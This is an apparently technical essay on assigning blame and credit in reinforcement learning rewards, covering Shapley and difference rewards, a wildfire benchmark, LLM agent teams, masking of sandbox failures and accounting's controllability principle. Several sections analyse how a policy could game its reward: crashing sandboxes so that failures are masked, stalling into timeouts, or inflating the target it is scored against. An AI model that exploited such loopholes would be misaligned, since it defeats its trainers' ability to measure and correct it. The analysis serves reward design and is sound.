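| Rule | Memory policy's blame, score 0 | Memory policy's blame, score 2 | Total blame in each case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal contribution | 10 | 8 | 20, then 8 |
| Shapley value | 5 | 8 | 10, then 8 |
| Average participation | 5 | 5.33 | 10, then 5.33 |

A policy trained to minimise its Shapley blame would prefer the worse mistake, because somebody else could have repaired it. Marginal contribution never has this fault, but it assigns 20 in blame for a loss of 10. Average participation is a compromise that divides what each group could have recovered equally among the members who matter, then averages over groups. This usually leaves some of the loss unassigned. The method is guaranteed not to penalise improvement only while the same agents matter. Here the scheduler drops out, so the policy's blame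 still rises from 5 to 5.33 when the policy improves.

The problem also appeared in their experiments. In one, two agents steered a single figure across a grid with hazards, and the second agent could override the first but incurred a penalty for doing so. The second agent performed best when its model of the first was accurate. Marginal contribution and average participation assigned it the least blame in that case, but the Shapley value and the Banzhaf index did not.

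Another experiment varied how many of four agents, all making the same wrong choice, had to change for the team to succeed. When one was enough, marginal contribution assigned the team too much blame, as the difference reward does in the kill that needed both causes. When two had to change, it assigned no blame, as in the kill where either cause sufficed. The total blame under the Shapley value was the same in every case.

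All this assumes that the agents' policies are known, but usually someone has to estimate them. Triantafyllou and colleagues found that using a single best estimate typically assigns an agent too much blame, and that the excess grows with the uncertainty. Their alternative computes the agent's blame under every policy consistent with the evidence and takes the lowest figure. This avoids over-blaming any agent because of the investigator's ignorance, but it leaves more of the loss unassigned.

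### Fault by rule

Fixed rules avoid most of this computation. Some driving benchmarks, for instance, count only the collisions for which a set of rules puts the tested car at fault. Suppose one rule is that a car hit from behind is not at fault. A careful policy then isn't penalized for tailgaters, nobody has to simulate anything, and anyone can check the verdict. But a policy that brakes sharply for no reason isn't penalized either. A difference reward would penalize it, because the collision would not have happened had the car kept its speed. The label on a memory kill is a similar rule, and it likewise doesn't cover the dead neighbours in the earlier example.

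Herlau (2022), in *Moral reinforcement learning using actual causation*, derives fault from a causal model instead of a list of cases. In his example, a camper named Albert gets a reward of 10 for camping in a safe place or 20 for camping in an easier, unsafe place. Unsafe camping burns down the forest, which carries a penalty of 100, but a pyromaniac will burn it down in any case. If Albert is penalized for the fire whoever starts it, he ends with −90 for camping safely and −80 for camping unsafely, so a policy trained on this reward learns to camp unsafely. A difference reward also favors unsafe camping, since the forest burns either way.

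Herlau charges the agent only when its action was an "actual cause" of the harm. Roughly, this means that the action and the harm both occurred, and that the harm depends on the action under some setting of the other factors. Without the pyromaniac, the forest burns only if Albert camps unsafely, so unsafe camping counts as a cause even though the forest would have burned anyway. With full blame for the fire, Albert now gets 20 − 100 = −80 for the unsafe place and 10 for the safe one.

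The method must also determine which events the agent can influence, and how often events occur can be misleading. If Albert burns the forest first, the pyromaniac never gets the chance, so Albert's choice appears to control the pyromaniac. Herlau therefore measures blame by how much sooner an action makes the event happen, compared with the action that would delay it longest. Counts of memory kills can mislead in the same way. A job killed early by a tight limit cannot be killed later by background pressure, so tight limits reduce the number of background kills without making the machine safer.

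For the kill that either cause alone would have produced, Herlau's rule would charge the policy 1, compared with one half under the Shapley value and 0 under the difference reward. If the background pressure is permanent, a charge of 1 trains the policy to give up memory without preventing any kills. If the pressure may ease after training, the same charge trains a habit that can prevent kills once it does. Herlau's reason for the rule is moral, that an agent shouldn't cause harm even when the harm is inevitable. He demonstrated the method only on this toy problem, and it requires someone to draw a correct causal diagram.

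### A test on simulated wildfires

Moghaddasi's benchmark compares several of these signals under one learning algorithm. Fire spreads at random over a 64-by-64 grid for up to 100 steps while four hand crews, two bulldozers and two aircraft try to contain it. Each agent chooses among 20 combinations of movement and suppression at every step. The simulator can save any moment, including the state of its random number generator, and replay it with one thing changed.

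Moghaddasi trained teams on four signals, with eight runs per signal, and tested them on thirty new fires. The burn score is how long each cell burned, capped and averaged over the map, so lower is better. The figures are averages over the middle half of the runs.

| Signal | What each agent receives | Burn score |
|---|---|---|
| Shared reward | The whole team's result | 26.6% |
| Local reward | A payment for each cell it treats in or next to the fire | 24.7% |
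| Difference reward | The burning that its treatment prevented in that step, found by replay | 20.9% |
| Learned credit | The output of a COMA-style critic | 27.0% |

The difference reward beat each of the other three rewards in all eight pairs of runs that shared a random seed. It led the shared reward by an average of 5.76 percentage points (95% interval 3.65 to 7.73). That lead grew to about ten points (11.3% against 21.2%) when Moghaddasi made ground crews carry their own water and let firebreaks start from burned ground. The local reward came second in both versions. It credits two crews for treating the same cell, and it credits work near the fire that saves nothing.

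The replay covered only one step, so the agents got no credit when a firebreak stopped the fire ten steps later. The difference reward still performed best, even though it left out part of what the agents contributed.

The learned critic did no better than the shared reward. In half of its runs, the policy's action scores had drifted so far outside their permitted range that learning had stopped. This fault doesn't explain the result, because with the range removed, the critic's teams scored 27.3% and did worse than the shared reward in all eight pairs. Training the critic on replayed outcomes of actions the agents had not taken gave 26.9%, again worse in every pair.

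Moghaddasi then tested four of the critics by comparing the credit they assigned with the credit measured by replaying all 20 of one agent's actions to the end of the episode. The critics accounted for 91% to 95% of the variation in returns, but the credit they assigned was 9 to 16 times too large with 16 replays per action, and 20 to 42 times too large at earlier moments with 64 replays. More replays raise the ratio because they reduce the noise that inflates the measured credit, so even the higher figures are probably underestimates.

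The size of the credit alone might be harmless. The learning algorithm rescales credit in every batch, so credit that was uniformly ten times too large would produce the same updates. Two other findings are more concerning. Each critic ranked the 20 actions in almost the same order for hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft, and so did untrained critics of the same design. In 19 to 47 of each critic's 64 test cases, all 20 actions led to the same return in every replay, yet the critic still gave some actions more credit than others. In the remaining cases, even 256 replays per action left too much noise to tell whether the critics ranked the actions wrongly.

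The result comes from one simulator and one family of critics, but it is strongly one-sided, and it goes against the intuition that any individual credit must be better than none. A designer who can replay the system has good reason to use a difference reward. If the counterfactual would have to be learned, the designer should check the credit itself, because a critic's accuracy on returns is a poor guide to the accuracy of its credit.

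### Teams of language models

One can replay a conversation between language models without a particular message to see what it contributed, but Zhang cautions that feeding the text back in does not restore the model's internal sampling state or the web pages and tools it was using. In a second survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, Zhang (2026) tagged 84 works up to May 2026 and found only one that explicitly estimated a single message's contribution. Most of the methods that assign credit assign it to whole agents or roles.

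*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) introduces a method of this kind called SHARP, for teams in which a planner hands out subtasks and workers carry them out with tools. Every member receives the team's result, a payment for valid tool calls and a credit of its own. The paper presents this credit as an approximation to the Shapley value, but the formula for a worker is

credit = R(full team) − R(team without this worker),

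where R is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. That is a difference reward. A worker whose contribution a colleague duplicated gets 0 from it, where the Shapley value would give one half. The planner receives a multiple of its workers' average credit, with negative credits counted as zero.

SHARP averaged 32.56 over four question-answering benchmarks, against 30.81 for the best rival, a planner-and-worker method that gives every agent the same reward. Part of that gap may come from SHARP's reward for tool calls. A test on MuSiQue, a set of multi-step reasoning questions, better isolates the effect of individual credit. Accuracy was 47.00 without it, 47.60 with credit for the planner only, 48.00 with credit for the workers only and 50.76 with both. SHARP also raised the share of worker calls that helped the final answer from 11.03% to 12.96% and cut the share that harmed it from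 5.48% to 4.40%. In the other 83% or so, removing the worker did not change whether the answer was right, so most calls earned no individual credit and their training signal had to come from the shared result.

Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, study a smaller team, in which a "Thinker" writes out some reasoning on a mathematics problem and a "Solver" reads it and answers. The Thinker's credit is the team's score minus the Solver's score when it works alone. The Thinker gets no credit if the Solver could have managed without help, which removes the reward for idling that a shared outcome provides. Li and colleagues show that the subtraction, like a baseline, leaves the average update unchanged as long as the solo attempt doesn't depend on what the Thinker wrote. It reduces the noise only if the solo score is a better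 baseline than zero. The Solver's credit can't be calculated the same way, because without the Solver there is no answer to score, so it learns from a mixture of team and solo results.

The gains were small and uneven. With one training algorithm, counterfactual credit beat the shared reward on the MATH500 benchmark for all four models tested, by 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points. On AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems, it raised one model's score from 25 to 35 (four problems) and lowered another's from 57.5 to 45 (five problems). With a second algorithm, one model scored 84.4 on MATH500 with counterfactual credit and 87.0 with the shared reward. The method uses extra computation for the solo attempts, which the comparisons don't correct for.

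In the third study, rewarding agents according to the effect of removing them did more harm than good. Baba, Kishikawa and Kodera (2026), in *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation*, trained four models to write reports on chest X-rays. Three describe the left, right and central regions, and the fourth combines their notes into the final report. The main version rewarded all four for the quality of that report. For comparison, Baba and colleagues rewarded each regional model by how much the quality dropped when the fourth model rewrote the report without that regional model's notes.

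| Measure of clinical accuracy (MIMIC-CXR test set) | Shared reward | Reward from removing notes |
|---|---|---|
| RadGraph F1 | 0.316 | 0.292 |
| CheXbert F1 | 0.556 | 0.518 |
| GREEN | 0.398 | 0.369 |

The shared reward also did best on all three measures on a second dataset. Baba and colleagues suggest that the fault lay in comparing reports written from three sets of notes with reports written from two. The combining model always has three sets in normal use, so the drop in quality would reflect how well it handles an unfamiliar gap as well as what the missing notes were worth. They didn't test this explanation separately, but it fits the contrast with the wildfires, where it is ordinary for one crew to treat nothing in a step and the simulator handles that exactly.

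If the explanation is right, a designer could replace the missing notes with others the same model might have written, which is in effect what COMA does by averaging over actions. The combining model would then get the kind of input it is used to. The default for the memory policy needs the same care. The ordinary loose limit is a better default than no limit at all, at least as long as the other controllers don't react to the choice. If the machine never runs jobs without a limit, a comparison against that default measures how the machine copes with an unlimited job.

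## Leaving the term out of the reward

Suppose the tight limit killed the job in an extra 0.5% of intervals instead of an extra 2%. The memory it saves would still be worth 0.01 per interval, so the tight limit would now be the better choice by 0.005. A policy whose reward leaves out kills would learn to choose the tight limit almost at once, because it would receive 0.01 for every tight limit and nothing for a loose one. A policy penalized for every kill would have to detect the 0.005 difference despite many background kills. By the earlier formula, that takes about 58,000 intervals under each limit. After 1,000 intervals under each, the policy would still have a 36% chance of ranking the loose limit higher.

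Leaving the term out introduces a fixed error equal to the penalty for the kills the policy causes, while keeping it in adds noise that grows with the kills everything else causes. When the policy barely affects an event, the error is small and the noise is large, so training on a limited budget may produce a better policy without the term.

Penalizing the policy only for its share of the kills would remove the noise if the share is computed correctly. Suppose a labelling program wrongly blames the tight limit for one in ten of the background kills that occur under it, because the job was close to its limit at the time. The policy is then penalized for kills in 1.5% of intervals instead of 0.5%, and it learns to choose the loose limit. Without a kill term in the reward, it would have correctly chosen the tight one. Errors of this kind are realistic, as the learned critics in the wildfire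 benchmark showed.

A small error in the reward can also have a large effect on behaviour. In the main example of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), reaching the real goal earns a large reward but then keeps the agent in an ordinary state for a very long time. If the designer adds even a small reward for a state that is only a step towards the goal, the policy with the highest average reward stays at that step forever. This supports the worry about wrong shares, but omitting a term is also an error, and it is the safer one only if the policy has little influence over the event.

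### Dropping, restricting and masking

Designers drop the term, restrict it, or mask episodes. Dropping it removes the penalty for every kill. Restricting it means counting only the events the policy can influence, so a policy that controls one job among fifty-one is penalized when that job is killed but not when its neighbours are. Masking keeps the term but removes some episodes from the training data, usually because something outside the policy failed during them.

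In the original example, where a tight limit adds 2% of kills, the three have different effects:

| Method | Loose limit, average reward | Tight limit, average reward | Better limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the term | 0 | +0.010 | Tight |
| Count only the policy's own job | −0.100 | −0.110 | Loose |
| Mask intervals with fatal background pressure | 0 | −0.012 | Loose |

Restricting the term changes nothing in this example, because there is only one job and background pressure kills that job too. Restriction would help if there were fifty neighbours, because it would remove their noise. Masking removes the background kills. It resembles penalizing kills according to their cause, except that a masked interval contributes nothing, not even the memory saved. Because fewer intervals remain, the same number of limit kills makes up 2.2% of them instead of 2%.

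### Counting only the jobs a scheduler can affect

Cunha and Chaimowicz (2021), in *On the impact of MDP design for Reinforcement Learning agents in Resource Management*, restricted the reward of a program that schedules jobs on a simulated computing cluster. The aim was a low average slowdown, which is the time from a job's submission to its completion divided by the time it takes to run. A job that waits three steps and runs for two has a slowdown of 5/2. In the original design, the reward at each step was

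−Σ 1/t(j),

where t(j) is the running time of job j and the sum covers every job in the system. Added up over a job's whole stay, these penalties equal its slowdown.

The scheduler could choose only among the first ten jobs in the queue, so Cunha and Chaimowicz limited the sum to those ten. Dropping the jobs that are already running loses little, because a running job of length t adds 1/t at each of its t steps, for a total of 1 whatever the scheduler does next. But the limit also drops the jobs further back in the queue, and the scheduler affects how long those wait by how quickly it clears the first ten. In principle, the scheduler could leave long jobs, which add little to the sum at each step, in the ten places and keep short jobs waiting behind them without penalty.

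Cunha and Chaimowicz tested the new reward together with two other changes. They made the description of the cluster more compact, and they called the scheduler only when it could start a job. The latter is itself a kind of masking, since it removes the steps at which every action has the same result. In the ten scenarios they reported in which the designs performed differently, schedulers with all three changes had significantly lower slowdown than the original in five and significantly higher slowdown in one. The tests compare all three changes together with the original design, so they are weak evidence for the restricted reward on its own.

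### Failures of the infrastructure

Masking is now common in training language models that act as agents. The model works on a task in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and a program then checks whether it succeeded. Sandboxes and checking programs fail often enough to affect training.

A simple kind of masking applies even when nothing breaks. The record of an agent's work mixes text the model wrote with text its tools returned, such as search results. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models, requires that when a model learns by imitating such records, the training loss cover only the text the model wrote. A model also trained to predict the tools' output learns to invent results instead of calling the tool. The loss keeps falling while this happens, so monitoring it doesn't reveal the problem.

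*Recursive AI-Led Development of Frontier Industrial Coding Model* (Yang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes infrastructure failures that affected a model's reward. An AI agent, following procedures that people had written, trained the model, iCoder-27B, to design computer chips and write code for graphics processors. In one case the test program tried to open a missing file before it reached the model's design. In another, the chip simulator was the wrong version. Scoring these attempts as failures penalised whole families of tasks and trained the model as if it had caused the infrastructure failures.

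The choice of score matters because of the training method. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) has the model attempt the same task several times, subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result, called the advantage, sets how strongly training pushes the model towards or away from that attempt. Suppose that four of eight attempts are correct, two are wrong, and two never receive a verdict because the simulator crashed.

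| Treatment of the two attempts without a verdict | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong | Advantage without a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score them 0, like wrong answers | +0.94 | −0.94 | −0.94 |
| Score them −1 | +0.85 | −0.28 | −1.41 |
| Give them the average of the other six | +0.76 | −1.53 | 0 |
| Leave them out of every calculation | +0.65 | −1.29 | 0 |

A score of 0 pushes the model away from answers that may have been right. A score of −1 pushes it away from them more strongly than from answers known to be wrong. Using the average score makes the group appear more uniform than it is, which enlarges the other advantages, here by 18%.

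Yang and colleagues left out attempts that received no verdict. The training program retries an attempt when the error appears on a closed list of system failures. If there is still no verdict, it marks the attempt with −1, a value outside the normal range of rewards, and excludes it from the average, the standard deviation and the loss. If too many attempts lack a verdict, training stops. The finished model scored 18.4 percentage points higher than the starting model on RTLLM, a chip-design benchmark, but so much else changed during training that the gain is weak evidence about the effect of excluding these attempts.

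In *ClawGym II*, Song, Bai and colleagues (2026) made a similar choice when training models to work inside existing agent software. They excluded attempts with explicit sandbox failures, such as a sandbox that doesn't start, from both the advantage calculation and the update.

Breakdowns can affect a large part of the data. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) analysed how agents fail on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, and filtered out roughly 27% of trials as infrastructure failures. If breakdowns hit attempts at random at that rate and counted as failures, a model that solves 60% of its tasks would appear to solve about 44%. These were evaluation trials, so the rate in a training run could be quite different.

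### Failures that the policy can cause

Masking assumes that the policy didn't cause the breakdown, but a model that writes and runs its own code can cause one by filling the memory, starting an endless loop or crashing the sandbox.

Suppose a careful program solves 50% of tasks and never crashes. A memory-hungry one crashes the sandbox in 40% of attempts and solves 60% of the rest, which is 36% of all attempts. If crashes count as failures, training favours the careful program, 50 to 36. If the designer masks them, training favours the memory-hungry one, 60 to 50. In general, let m(a) be the probability that action a leads to a masked failure and s(a) the probability of success in the remaining attempts. Scoring the failures as zero ranks actions by

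(1 − m(a)) · s(a),

whereas masking ranks them by s(a) alone. The rankings agree when m is the same for every action. When it isn't, masking hides one of the ways in which the actions differ, a problem statisticians call selection bias.

*Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) describes agents trained on AppWorld, a simulated collection of everyday apps that an agent operates by writing code. An attempt that times out because the policy wrote an infinite loop scores zero, just like a wrong answer. The system drops an attempt only when it attributes the fault to itself. One such fault is the background kill from the memory example, in which the operating system kills a process for lack of memory while a different attempt on the same process was using the memory. The paper cautions that this attribution is "a serving-layer heuristic, not a proof".

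Other filters can remove failures that the policy caused. Song and colleagues also discard attempts whose record splits into too many branches, because this typically indicates repeated or failed generation. The policy often causes this itself, so discarding these attempts removes a penalty that might have discouraged the behaviour. Yang and colleagues include simulation timeouts and GPU failures among the events that can prevent a verdict, and bad code could cause either. In the same project, the training program ran out of memory because some of the model's responses were very long, and the longest repeated fragments of reasoning or code.

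Retries help only partly, because the failures that remain may be mostly the policy's own. Suppose chance faults prevent a verdict in 5% of attempts, and another 1% of answers always crash the checker. Before any retry, the policy causes about 17% of the missing verdicts. If chance faults strike independently each time, a single retry clears nearly all of them but none of the crashes the policy causes, which then account for about 80% of the verdicts still missing. Masking those cases would mostly keep the policy's own failures out of the reward. The actual share depends on the kind of fault, since a missing file or wrong simulator version is not caused by the policy but would also survive the retry.

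A closed list of excused failures limits the damage because any other failure counts against the policy until somebody examines it. Buchanan and colleagues' filter instead keeps only passes, completed wrong answers and timeouts. That suits an analysis of how agents fail, where a stray infrastructure fault would distort the results. In training, however, the filter would excuse any new kind of crash the policy discovered.

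A failure's timing is better evidence of whether the agent caused it than its type is. In its analysis of 746 failed trials on long software projects, *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) excluded 141 as infrastructure crashes because the agent had not yet done anything. This rule is safe because an agent can't cause a crash before its first action, but it doesn't cover later breakdowns.

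Timeouts matter most because they are so common, making up 165 of the 526 failures that Desai and colleagues attributed to the agents and over half of the failed trials on Terminal-Bench. If a policy could avoid a bad score by timing out, it would have an incentive to stall on hard tasks. Buchanan and colleagues instead grade whatever the agent has produced when time runs out, and 11.8% of timed-out trials pass.

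Counting timeouts has a drawback, because the policy doesn't fully control its own speed. GPT 5.4 scored about 20 percentage points higher with one harness (the software that connects a model to its tools) than with another, and most of the gap disappeared when Buchanan and colleagues extended the time limit. A training run that counts timeouts would therefore also penalize the model for a slow harness. Counting timeouts is still usually better than excusing them, because it mainly adds noise if the harness is equally slow for every action, while excusing them gives the policy something to exploit.

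### The same dispute in management accounting

Accountants have long argued over whether to judge managers on results they only partly control. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) points out that writing a reward function closely resembles the economists' principal–agent problem, in which an employer designs incentives for someone whose actions the employer can't fully observe.

The traditional answer is the controllability principle. *Noncontrollable Costs and Responsibility Accounting* (1985) quotes Baiman's statement of it, that a person should be evaluated only on the factors he controls. Baiman notes that people usually take this to mean the outcomes the person affects. The memory policy controls the limit but only affects the kills, so the strict reading would drop the kill term from the reward and the usual reading would keep it.

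The economist Bengt Holmström offered a different test in 1979, now known as the informativeness principle. An employer should use any signal that reveals something further about the employee's effort. If x is the output, y an additional signal and a the effort, then y is worth using unless the probability of seeing both can be written as

f(x, y | a) = g(x, y) · h(x, a).

When this holds, anyone who knows x learns nothing more about a from y.

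The test can favour signals the employee has no control over. A kill is 1.2 times as likely under a tight limit as under a loose one, so by itself it is weak evidence about the policy's choice. A log of background pressure, which the policy can't influence, helps interpret the kill. If the pressure was fatal, the kill was equally likely under either limit and provides no evidence about the choice. If it wasn't, the kill could only have happened under a tight limit, so the policy must have chosen one.

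*The Controllability Principle in Responsibility Accounting* (Antle and Demski, 1988) reconciles the two principles by defining control in terms of information. In this sense, a manager controls a measure if it still carries information about the manager's actions once the other measures are known. The pressure log meets this condition when combined with the record of kills, but not on its own. This is a reason for a reward designer to measure the background and subtract it, as Mao and colleagues' baseline does, rather than ignore the kills.

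However, *A teaching note on the controllability “Principle” and performance measurement* uses numerical examples to show that a measure can be informative about what employees did without being useful for evaluating them. This can happen when the measure covers an intermediate task, such as preparing items before final assembly.

The boundary of control is also hard to settle in practice. In *What Is This Thing Called Controllability?*, Chua, Graaf and Kraus (2026) studied the redesign over several years of a system for measuring the quality of Swedish municipalities' services. What counted as controllable kept shifting, according to the Stockholm School of Economics' *What is controllability in municipality governance?*. A reward designer faces the same difficulty whenever the policy gains a new action or another program starts to respond to the policy.

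One argument for the controllability principle is that employees dislike risk, so an employer who ties their pay to luck must pay them more on average. This argument doesn't carry over to a policy trained on expected reward, because that objective is risk-neutral.

An argument for keeping the term in the reward may carry over from research on people. In *The (Un)Controllability Principle*, Zureich (2023) proposes that people focused on a goal ignore information that seems irrelevant to it. Holding them accountable for something they don't control, such as their peers' performance, can then improve their decisions because they start to learn from it. A decision-making experiment supported the theory. A neural network doesn't divide its attention in quite this way, but training shapes its internal features according to what affects the reward. A policy that is never penalized for kills has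 less reason to develop features that track pressure on the machine, even when those features would help it set better limits.

### When the event costs nothing

The main objection to dropping the term is that the policy becomes indifferent to the event. In the original example it then chooses the tight limit, and two more jobs die in every hundred intervals. The loss is small only because the policy has just two limits to choose from. Add a very tight limit that saves memory worth 0.03 and kills the job in a further 40% of intervals. Without a charge for kills, the policy chooses this limit, whose true value is

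−0.10 − 0.40 + 0.03 = −0.47 per interval.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a general version of this result in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021). They describe the world by L attributes. People want more of each attribute, and each has a minimum value. Resources are limited, so the agent can get more of one attribute by giving up some of another. The agent maximises a proxy for what people want, which is a continuous function of fewer than L attributes and strictly increases in each of them. If the optimisation converges, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its minimum.

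The proof is by contradiction. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum at the end, the agent could lower it a little, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, and get a higher score, so the optimisation would not have finished. A second theorem gives conditions under which final true utility falls below any chosen level if the minimum for an omitted attribute is low enough.

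The result may not apply where one of its assumptions fails. The memory policy can trade the job's survival for saved memory, so the theorem covers the kills that the limit causes. It doesn't cover the 10% caused by background pressure, because the policy gains nothing by changing them. It also doesn't cover a policy that stops improving early, or one with too few actions to push survival to its minimum. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find that true utility and the proxy eventually diverge, so mild optimisation may do some good first.

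The theorem weakens the opening argument for omitting the term. A designer who sees that the policy barely affects kills has seen this only for the actions it has taken so far. Training without the term rewards the policy for finding actions that save memory, even if they affect kills much more. A small measured influence is therefore a good reason to leave the term out only if none of the available actions can affect kills much.

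Those who favor leaving the term out reply that something other than the reward can deal with kills. One option is to train the policy to save as much memory as possible while keeping the kill rate below a ceiling. A common way to do this is to subtract λ from the reward for each kill and raise λ whenever the rate is too high. Once λ exceeds one half, the loose limit becomes the better choice. But this puts the term back into the reward, with a weight set during training, and the attribution problem returns with it. If background pressure rose to 12%, no choice of limit could meet a ceiling of 11% on all kills, and the penalty would keep growing.

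A fixed rule avoids this. For example, a program could reject any limit below the job's recent peak use plus a margin. Kills would play no part in the reward, so nobody would have to work out their causes. In the theorem's terms, the rule raises the minimum. The policy will still lower limits to that minimum, so the result depends on how well the margin is chosen. A rule that always forces the loose limit is right when the tight limit adds 2% of kills but wrong when it adds 0.5%.

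A monitor separate from the policy could instead track the kill rate and restore the original limits if it rose. Its data would be as noisy as those of a policy penalized in full, so it would also need about 3,800 intervals under each limit, or about 380 with reliable labels. A monitor that pools data from a thousand similar machines could collect 3,800 intervals' worth in four intervals, but the limits would kill more than 70 jobs in the meantime.

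## Giving the policy direct control of the event

Each way of penalizing kills considered so far adjusts the reward to suit a policy with little control over them. A designer can instead keep the full penalty and give the policy more control. In the example, this means letting the policy kill jobs itself.

Suppose a job is still within its limit but its memory use is climbing fast. If it keeps running, it has a 30% chance of exhausting the machine's memory, which would kill five jobs including itself. Killing it now loses one job, while leaving it running loses 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 jobs on average, so killing it saves an average of 0.5 jobs. Tightening the limit may be too slow, because VERA's policy can cut a limit by at most a tenth every two seconds and so needs 14 seconds to halve one. A kill command frees all the job's memory at once.

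The policy could also learn fairly quickly when to use the command. An ordered kill happens in the same interval as the order, so it is clear which action caused it. By the earlier formula, the policy needs about 165 trials of each choice to learn that killing such a job is better than leaving it, compared with about 15,000 to learn that the loose limit is better than the tight one. It needs fewer trials because the difference in reward between the choices is larger.

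Policies in training also choose partly at random. If the policy kills some climbing jobs and spares others by chance, the two groups were alike beforehand, so the difference in later deaths measures the effect of killing a job. Records of a human operator's kills don't allow this comparison, because operators tend to kill the jobs that look most dangerous.

A fixed rule could also kill climbing jobs, but the right threshold depends on how many jobs are at risk. With five at risk, killing one is worthwhile if the chance of a crash is above 20%, but with two, the chance must be above 50%. A programmer could write that adjustment into the rule, but a policy can also learn adjustments that the programmer didn't think of.

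The final argument is that responsibility should match authority, as a matter of fairness and good management. Accountants usually apply this controllability principle by narrowing what a manager answers for. Widening the manager's authority satisfies the principle equally well, and the owner of the jobs still has someone who answers for every death.

### Whether the lever repairs credit assignment

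In the first section's example, a kill command raised the share of kills caused by the policy from at most two in twelve to at most ten in twenty. This increase overstates how much cleaner the signal became, because it comes entirely from eight kills that the policy added. There are still ten background kills in every hundred intervals, and the policy is still penalized for all of them.

The command doesn't help the policy choose between limits either. Suppose the policy orders kills at random in 8% of intervals under both limits. The table shows how many intervals are needed under each limit to detect that tight limits kill more jobs.

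| What the learner has | Intervals under each limit |
|---|---|
| A count of kills | 3,800 |
| A kill command, with all kills counted together | 6,000 |
| A kill command, with its own kills set aside | 4,200 |
| A record of what caused each kill, and no command | 380 |

Counting all kills together adds the kills the policy ordered to the noise. Excluding those kills avoids this but loses 8% of the data, because once the policy has killed a job in an interval, there is no way to tell what the limit would have done.

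With the lever, the policy can therefore easily learn the consequences of ordering a kill, because the cause of the kills it orders was never in doubt. The other kills are as noisy as before, so the consequences of its old actions are no clearer.

The argument from responsibility has a similar gap, because authority over an event includes the power to prevent it, and a kill command mostly provides the power to cause it. The command prevents deaths only in cases like the climbing job, where killing one job early saves several others. If background pressure comes from somebody else's program, the policy needs other powers before it can be held responsible for the resulting kills, such as adding memory or moving the job to another machine. A designer who wants the policy's authority to match a full penalty should add those powers first.

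Sometimes a policy gains the ability to end a job without anyone deciding to grant it. Pramono and colleagues explain that the standard Kubernetes tool for adjusting memory limits has to evict a running job and restart it to apply a new limit. A long scientific job that saves no checkpoints then loses all its work. A policy that acted through this tool would end the job every time it changed the limit. Kubernetes has since introduced a way to change limits without a restart.

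### A log instead of a lever

The last row of the table requires only a log of what triggered each kill, the same label used to penalize the policy by cause. The training program can then penalize the policy for kills at the policy's own limit, exactly as it would for kills ordered by command.

A log records the last step before a job's death, which may not be the cause that matters. For example, a loose limit may have let one job crowd out its neighbours. Giving the policy a kill command doesn't solve this problem and can make it worse. Suppose the policy kills eight jobs, five of which would have died from background pressure in the same interval. The log then shows eight kills by the policy, although it added only three deaths. Finding the number of added deaths requires comparing the outcome with what would have happened without the policy's actions, whether or not the policy has a kill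 command.

Logging also doesn't make rare events more frequent. VERA's penalty for exceeding the limit is well labelled but seldom applies during training, and Pramono and colleagues found that it did not always stop the policy from cutting the limit of a job already short of memory. They added a penalty of 0.2 for lowering the limit while the job's memory failures were high, because such failures can appear before the job exceeds its limit. This gives the policy immediate feedback on a dangerous action, which is one of the main advantages of direct control, without letting it kill jobs.

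### Steering another controller

Many real policies have a control that is more direct than a memory limit but less direct than a kill command. Autoscaling, for example, means adding and removing copies of a program, called replicas, as demand changes. *Mitigating Temporal Blindness in Kubernetes Autoscaling* (Shaikh, Reali and Femminella, 2026) describes a policy trained to do this for edge computing, where programs run on small clusters near their users. The policy is penalized for slow responses.

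Once a minute, the policy chooses a target for processor use, from 30% to 90%, and Kubernetes' own scaler adds or removes replicas to meet it. The policy also limits how many requests the gateway, the program that receives them, lets through.

Shaikh and colleagues replayed recorded traffic from Microsoft's Azure Functions service on two clusters and trained the policy several times from different random starting points. The policy processes its last eight observations with a two-layer memory network and an attention mechanism that weights them by importance. Shaikh and colleagues compared it with a policy with a simpler memory, Kubernetes' scaler fixed at a 50% target, and KEDA, a scaler that reacts to incoming events.

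| Controller | Time with average latency within 50 ms | Replicas |
|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | 98.8% | About 24 on average |
| Learned policy, simpler memory | 49.6% | Two or fewer for 95.9% of the time |
| Kubernetes' scaler, fixed target | 43.5% | About 1.5 on average |
| KEDA | 100% | About four times the learned policy's |

The learned policy did far better than the scaler with a fixed 50% target, but it used about sixteen times as many replicas. It chose the 30% target at most steps, so a scaler fixed at 30% would be a fairer comparison. The policy's result against KEDA is more impressive, since it nearly matched KEDA's average latency with a quarter of the replicas. Its longest run of intervals with poor tail latency (the time within which 90% of requests finish) was also shorter, at five compared with KEDA's 24.

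The learned policy's advantage comes from adding the right number of replicas and keeping them until a burst of traffic is over. Shaikh and colleagues found that it follows demand rather than anticipating it, and these results give little support to the idea that a learned policy does better by reacting faster. The policy with the simpler memory had the same controls but hardly used them, so giving a policy control of an event doesn't guarantee that it will learn to use that control.

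The policy may also prefer the 30% target because of the reward. The formula in the study's first version gives a quarter of the weight to efficiency, and the policy gets the full efficiency score whenever processor use is within ten percentage points of the target it chose. Meeting a 30% target therefore scores as well on efficiency as meeting a 90% target, although it takes roughly three times as many replicas. Half the weight goes to low latency, and extra replicas reduce latency. The policy sets part of the standard used to score it, which is a risk whenever a setting it controls also appears in the reward.

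Shaikh and colleagues tested the policy without the gateway limit to isolate the limit's effect, and they also tested the fixed target, but each test was a single run on one cluster. Single runs are weak evidence for a system this variable. In the study's first version, the policy with the simpler memory kept latency within 50 ms 92.0% of the time. In the revised version, with repeated runs on two clusters, that fell to 49.6%. Other changes to the set-up may explain some of the drop, but a difference that large could easily hide or exaggerate the effect of one control.

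### Refusing traffic to look fast

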